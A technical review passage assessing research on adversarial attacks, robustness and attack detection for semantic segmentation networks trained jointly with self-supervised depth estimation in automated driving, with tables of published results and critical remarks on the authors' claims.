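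Their measure is the relative increase in error under attack, where the error for segmentation is 1 minus the intersection over union. A value of 0.5 means the attack increased the error by half, so lower is better. The PGD attack took 25 steps and could change each colour value by up to 8, the same limit as FGSM at ε = 8 in the Braunschweig tests. Auto-PGD is a stronger version that adjusts its step size as it runs.

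| Attack on segmentation | Segmentation alone | With depth, equal weights | With depth, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Depth did not help with equal weights. With tuned weights, it seemed to help a lot against PGD, but the benefit disappeared completely under Auto-PGD. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the tuned weights made the gradients less useful to an ordinary attack without removing the weakness.

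The small differences in the table do not show that depth makes segmentation more vulnerable. If an attack reduces the intersection over union to zero, the measure depends only on clean accuracy. It is then about 0.82 for a network with a clean score of 45% and 0.92 for one with 48%, so the more accurate network looks worse. However, the large gain from tuned weights also disappears, which is harder to dismiss.

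Additional tasks did help against attacks with a limit on their total size, but not reliably against attacks with a limit on each colour value once that limit exceeded 4. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task networks with a ResNet50 or ResNet152 encoder were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. This is a reason for caution about the Braunschweig results, which all come from the much smaller ResNet18.

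Given these findings, gradient masking could account for some of the gain in the in-domain comparison. Klingner and Fingscheidt used automatically tuned task weights, and the half of the gain that remained in domain appeared under FGSM, an even weaker attack than the PGD attack that misled Ghamizi and colleagues in their first test. Gradient masking cannot account for the noise results, because random noise does not use gradients. The noise tests are therefore the more trustworthy evidence on this question, and in them the gain under strong noise required video from another dataset.

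Repeating the FGSM comparison would require much stronger attacks, such as those in *TsallisPGD*. If the in-domain networks kept their advantage over the baseline, there would be stronger evidence that part of the gain comes from the depth task.

### Other self-supervised tasks and adversarial training

Image classification provides some evidence on whether the choice of task matters. In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) combined adversarial training with self-supervised tasks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One task was to predict an image's rotation, and another was to work out how its pieces had been shuffled. Both made the classifier more robust by a similar amount, without extra images. The result may not carry over to street scenes, but it strengthens the case for comparing depth with a simpler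 task.

Whether the additional task helped or harmed the network also depended on the strength of the attack and on how the task was included in training. In the simplest arrangement, where the additional task used only clean images, it raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.7% under weak attacks (size 0.1) but lowered it from 34.1% to 28.8% under attacks ten times as large. Accuracy under the larger attacks rose to 36.6% when Kucer and colleagues attacked the images for both tasks during training and used both losses to compute the attacks.

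Later work has continued to combine additional tasks with adversarial training. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reached 56.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and outperformed eight other adversarial training methods. It presents additional tasks as an alternative to collecting more data, almost the reverse of the Braunschweig interpretation. But its method also smooths the loss and continually rebalances clean and attacked images, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of the additional task.

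Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a further reason to include adversarial training for segmentation with depth. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, they trained networks on segmentation, depth and surface orientation in indoor scenes. Attacks reduced performance on their combined measure by 47% to 106%. The reduction can exceed 100% because depth errors can more than double. With adversarial training, the reduction was 6% to 29%.

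Zhang and colleagues also varied how many layers the tasks shared. More sharing made an attack on one task more damaging to the others. On NYUv2, an indoor dataset, this transfer increased 23-fold for attacks on segmentation and almost twofold for attacks on depth. The effect doesn't matter if the user deletes the depth decoder after training, as in the Braunschweig robustness tests, but it does matter if a system compares both outputs to detect an attack, because one change to the image could corrupt both.

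## Can depth and segmentation together reveal an attack or a failure?

The robustness experiments discarded the depth decoder after training. If a driving system keeps it, the system can use the depth map to check the segmentation. The outline of a car should appear at the same place in the image, the segmentation and the depth map. An attack will make these outlines disagree unless it corrupts both outputs in matching ways. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* to build a detector that could warn a vehicle's planning software when the network's output is unreliable.

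### Comparing edges

They used SGDepth's network without its masks for moving objects, again with Cityscapes labels and KITTI video. For each new image, the detector first extracts edges from the image, the depth map and the segmentation. An edge in the image is the difference in colour between neighbouring pixels, and an edge in the depth map is the difference in their inverse depth. In the segmentation, an edge exists wherever two neighbouring pixels belong to different classes.

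The detector then compares the edges in pairs: image with segmentation, image with depth, and segmentation with depth. Each comparison uses SSIM, the similarity measure from the photometric loss, and gives one score for the whole image. A low score means poor edge consistency.

Even clean images don't score perfectly, because shadows and road markings create image edges that neither output should contain. Klingner and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each pair from the scores of clean validation images, aiming for false alarms on 5% of them. The detector raises an alarm when at least two of the three scores fall below their thresholds. A badly wrong segmentation alone should trigger the alarm, since it will match neither the image nor the depth map.

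A false-alarm rate of 5% is convenient for comparing detectors but high for use in a car. The system runs at 20 frames per second, so it would raise one false alarm per second on average, probably in clusters because consecutive frames look alike. A new camera or city could also change the scores on clean images, and therefore the false-alarm rate.

### Training the outputs to agree

Klingner and colleagues expected a perturbation to stand out more if the edges agreed better to begin with, so they added an edge-consistency loss to training:

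J_total = J_seg + J_depth + μ · J_con

J_con is 1 minus the average SSIM between the edges of the three pairs. The loss takes the segmentation edges from the class probabilities because a map of final class decisions doesn't provide the gradients needed for training.

The weight μ is only 0.003, and the effect on clean KITTI images was small. Consistency rose from 0.20 to 0.21 for image and segmentation, from 0.34 to 0.36 for image and depth, and from 0.41 to 0.44 for segmentation and depth. When Klingner and colleagues applied a stronger consistency loss to image and depth alone, consistency for that pair rose to 0.52, but consistency between segmentation and depth fell to 0.24.

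### How much does the comparison of two tasks add?

The table gives the percentage of FGSM-attacked Cityscapes images that each detector caught. The average also includes ε = 16 and ε = 32, where every detector caught at least 99%. The baseline is Klingner and colleagues' reimplementation of a method by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, which uses the network's confidence in its predictions.

| Detector | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Average |
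|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Without the edge-consistency loss | 10 | 27 | 82 | 100 | 70 |
| Image and depth edges only | 8 | 35 | 97 | 100 | 73 |
| Image and segmentation edges only | 0 | 4 | 98 | 100 | 67 |
| Confidence baseline | 10 | 22 | 50 | 92 | 62 |

The full method clearly beats the baseline, and the additional loss helps at ε = 2 and ε = 4. But the vote adds little, since comparing only the image with the depth map gives an average of 73%, two points below the full method. Klingner and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign that their approach also suits single-task networks. It also means that most of the detection comes from checking depth against the image, and little from the agreement between the two tasks.

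How the detector compares edges matters more. Replacing SSIM with the mean absolute difference lowered the Cityscapes average to 60%, and marking edges only as "present" or "absent" lowered it to 54%.

No detector in the table is much use at ε = 1, although FGSM already does serious damage at that strength.

### Are all perturbations detected from ε = 8?

Klingner and colleagues write that their method reliably detects all perturbations with ε of 8 or more. Their results support this on Cityscapes, with one exception, but not on KITTI. The next table gives the percentage of images that the full method detected. BIM repeats the FGSM step several times, and O-PGD is a version of PGD designed to fool a network and its detector together.

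| Perturbation | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6 | 12 | 11 | 65 |
| FGSM | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| BIM | 28 | 74 | 86 | 99 |
| PGD | 31 | 71 | 85 | 100 |
| O-PGD | 26 | 62 | 89 | 100 |

On KITTI at ε = 8, the detector missed 88% of the images with salt-and-pepper noise, 38% of those under O-PGD, and more than a quarter under BIM and PGD. It caught more than 90% for every perturbation on both datasets only at ε = 16 and above, so 16 would have been a safer figure to state.

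Salt-and-pepper noise may go undetected because it changes very few pixels at this strength. Most small patches of the image stay exactly as they were, and the score averages over all patches. Klingner and colleagues point out that a missed perturbation does no harm if the outputs are still good, but they acknowledge that PGD at ε = 4 and below can fool the network "to a large degree" without being detected.

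Choosing the threshold also means balancing missed attacks against false alarms. For FGSM at ε = 4 on KITTI, accepting false alarms on 20% of clean images would raise detection from 42% to about 90%. At ε = 16, the scores of clean and attacked images no longer overlap, so a suitable threshold separates them perfectly.

### Can an informed attacker avoid detection?

The other strong claim is that the detector "cannot be fooled" even by an attacker who knows everything about the network and the detector. The paper's conclusion says only that such an attacker cannot *easily* fool it.

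Klingner and colleagues tried PGD attacks on segmentation, on depth and on both together. They then gave the attack the additional goal of keeping the edges consistent while damaging both outputs, with a weight of 0.01 or 1. Neither weight helped the attacker. On KITTI at ε = 8, the detector caught 74% of attacks on both tasks without the additional goal, and 76% and 77% with it. They attribute this to a conflict between the goals, since an output that is wrong everywhere can hardly have edges that match the image.

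This argument is sensible for an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible. But an attacker may only need the scene to be wrong in one important place and plausible everywhere else, and none of the experiments covers that case. The attack also optimised the training loss, which only approximates the detector's scores because the detector uses final class decisions. The experiments didn't try more weights, longer searches or goals closer to the real scores. The detector caught the informed attacks slightly more often, which suggests that the additional goal hardly influenced the search.

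Results on O-PGD are better evidence, since that attack had defeated several detectors for image classification. On KITTI at ε = 8, the detector also missed O-PGD more often than any other attack.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) discuss this detector among related work in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. They say such detectors are useful in practice but are "not hard defenses", because an attacker can construct images that mislead several tasks at once. They did not attack this detector, so their objection is one of principle, but their experiments on other defences show why it deserves attention. They ran ten attacks on every image, changing each colour value by at most 8, and kept the most damaging result. DDC-AT, the refined form of adversarial training, fell from about 64% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images to less than 0.1%.

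### Weak and local perturbations

Klingner and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their detector. It can miss weak perturbations that still do damage, and it might also miss damaging ones confined to a small part of the image, because each score describes the whole image. For local perturbations, they suggest running the detector separately on patches, but they did not test this.

For weak perturbations they propose combining detection with more robust training. The network would have to withstand perturbations up to some strength between ε = 4 and ε = 8, and the detector would catch everything stronger. This combination is attractive, but in the KITTI results several attacks between 8 and 16 still get past the detector. Training a network to withstand attacks is also harder than it seemed in 2022. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, the only Cityscapes networks that kept a meaningful score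 had trained exclusively on attacked images. They scored 16% to 21% under attack and only 31% to 35% on clean images, where ordinary networks score about twice as high.

Later work has also detected attacks without using depth. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) measured how uncertain a segmentation network is at each pixel, averaged this over the image and trained a small classifier to tell clean images from attacked ones. With the best threshold for each case, the classifier was right 89% of the time on average, across many attacks and five modern networks on Cityscapes. This is an accuracy, so it isn't comparable with detection rates at 5% false alarms. Maag and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the detector, which is an easier condition than the one Klingner's group tried to meet.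 But their method needs no depth decoder, and anyone proposing edge consistency today would have to show that it outperforms theirs.

### Predicting segmentation quality on the road

A year earlier, in *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, Klingner, Bär and colleagues (2021) had tried to estimate how good the segmentation is at a given moment, rather than give a yes-or-no alarm. A moving car can't compute the mIoU, because it has no labels to compare the segmentation with. But a car with a laser scanner can check its depth estimates, and the method predicts the mIoU from their accuracy.

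The depth accuracy A is the share of measured pixels where the predicted and measured distances differ by less than a factor of 1.25. A fitted curve converts it into a predicted score:

predicted mIoU = θ₀ + θ₁A + θ₂A²

Klingner and colleagues fitted the curve's three coefficients on 50 KITTI images with noise and attacks of many strengths, then tested the curve on 150 others. Their earlier version was off by 6.0 mIoU points on average. Training segmentation first, then the depth decoder, and finally both tasks together reduced the error to 5.3 points. The network trained this way scored 39.4% on clean images.

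On clean images, the two tasks' scores were not closely related, so an image with accurate depth could have poor segmentation, and vice versa. The method works because perturbations damage both outputs together. It can therefore measure how disturbed an image is, but it is a poor guide to which ordinary scenes are difficult. Sharing the encoder strengthens the link between the two outputs, and the prediction error was higher, at 7.6 points, with two separate networks. Damage that spreads through a shared encoder is a risk under attack, but here it helps the prediction. An attack designed to leave the depth output intact could make the prediction wrong, and the experiments did not include one.

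Averaging over 11 images reduced the error to 3.0 points, because errors on single images partly cancel out. In a real video, the frames would have to be about ten seconds apart to differ enough, which would delay the result by 50 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 700 metres in that time. Klingner and colleagues therefore recommend averaging for slow changes such as nightfall, and single images for sudden ones.

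### Fisheye cameras and later work

*SynDistNet* applied the joint training to fisheye cameras, whose very wide view helps a car see its immediate surroundings. Rebuilding one frame from another requires a different projection formula for these cameras. The network also uses the car's speed to learn absolute distances. In the thesis *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), Varun Ravi Kumar reports developing the architecture and writing the code, and attributes the filtering of moving objects to the collaboration with Braunschweig.

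On WoodScape, a fisheye dataset, segmentation alone scored 76.8% mIoU. Joint training raised this to 78.3%, and the full system, in which segmentation features also guide the distance decoder, reached 81.5%. The typical distance error (root mean square) fell from 2.32 to 1.71 metres. The full system also has a new type of encoder, so these gains can't be attributed to the second task alone. The experiments did not test robustness to noise or attacks. The paper's "robust" loss gives less weight to large errors during training.

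Fingscheidt's group has since worked on robustness without depth. In *A Re-Parameterized Vision Transformer (ReVT) for Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Termöhlen, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2023) tried to make networks trained on computer-generated street scenes work on real ones. They trained several copies of a network, some with different image alterations, and averaged the weights of their encoders. With three copies, this raised the score on real Cityscapes images from 44.3% to 47.5%. Like depth training, this method adds no computation when the network is used, but it needs neither video nor a second task.

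After moving to Qualcomm, Klingner returned to depth as a co-author of *S3PT* (Wozniak, Maurice and colleagues, 2024), which used laser-scanner depth to train an encoder before it learned any labels. The method groups similar parts of an image and trains the encoder to represent each group consistently. It penalizes grouping parts at different distances, so that two similar cars, one behind the other, would count as separate objects. The scanner is needed only for this training, which matters because most consumer cars do not have one.

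Adding the depth penalty raised segmentation on nuImages, another driving dataset, from 47.5% to 51.5% mIoU. With a much simpler decoder, the gain was ten points. The images were the same with and without the penalty, so extra data cannot explain these gains, though it might explain those in the Braunschweig experiments. This is good evidence that depth information itself can help segmentation, although the depth came from a sensor, not video. Wozniak and colleagues also tested transfer between nuImages and Cityscapes, where the complete method beat its predecessor, but they did not test noise or attacks.
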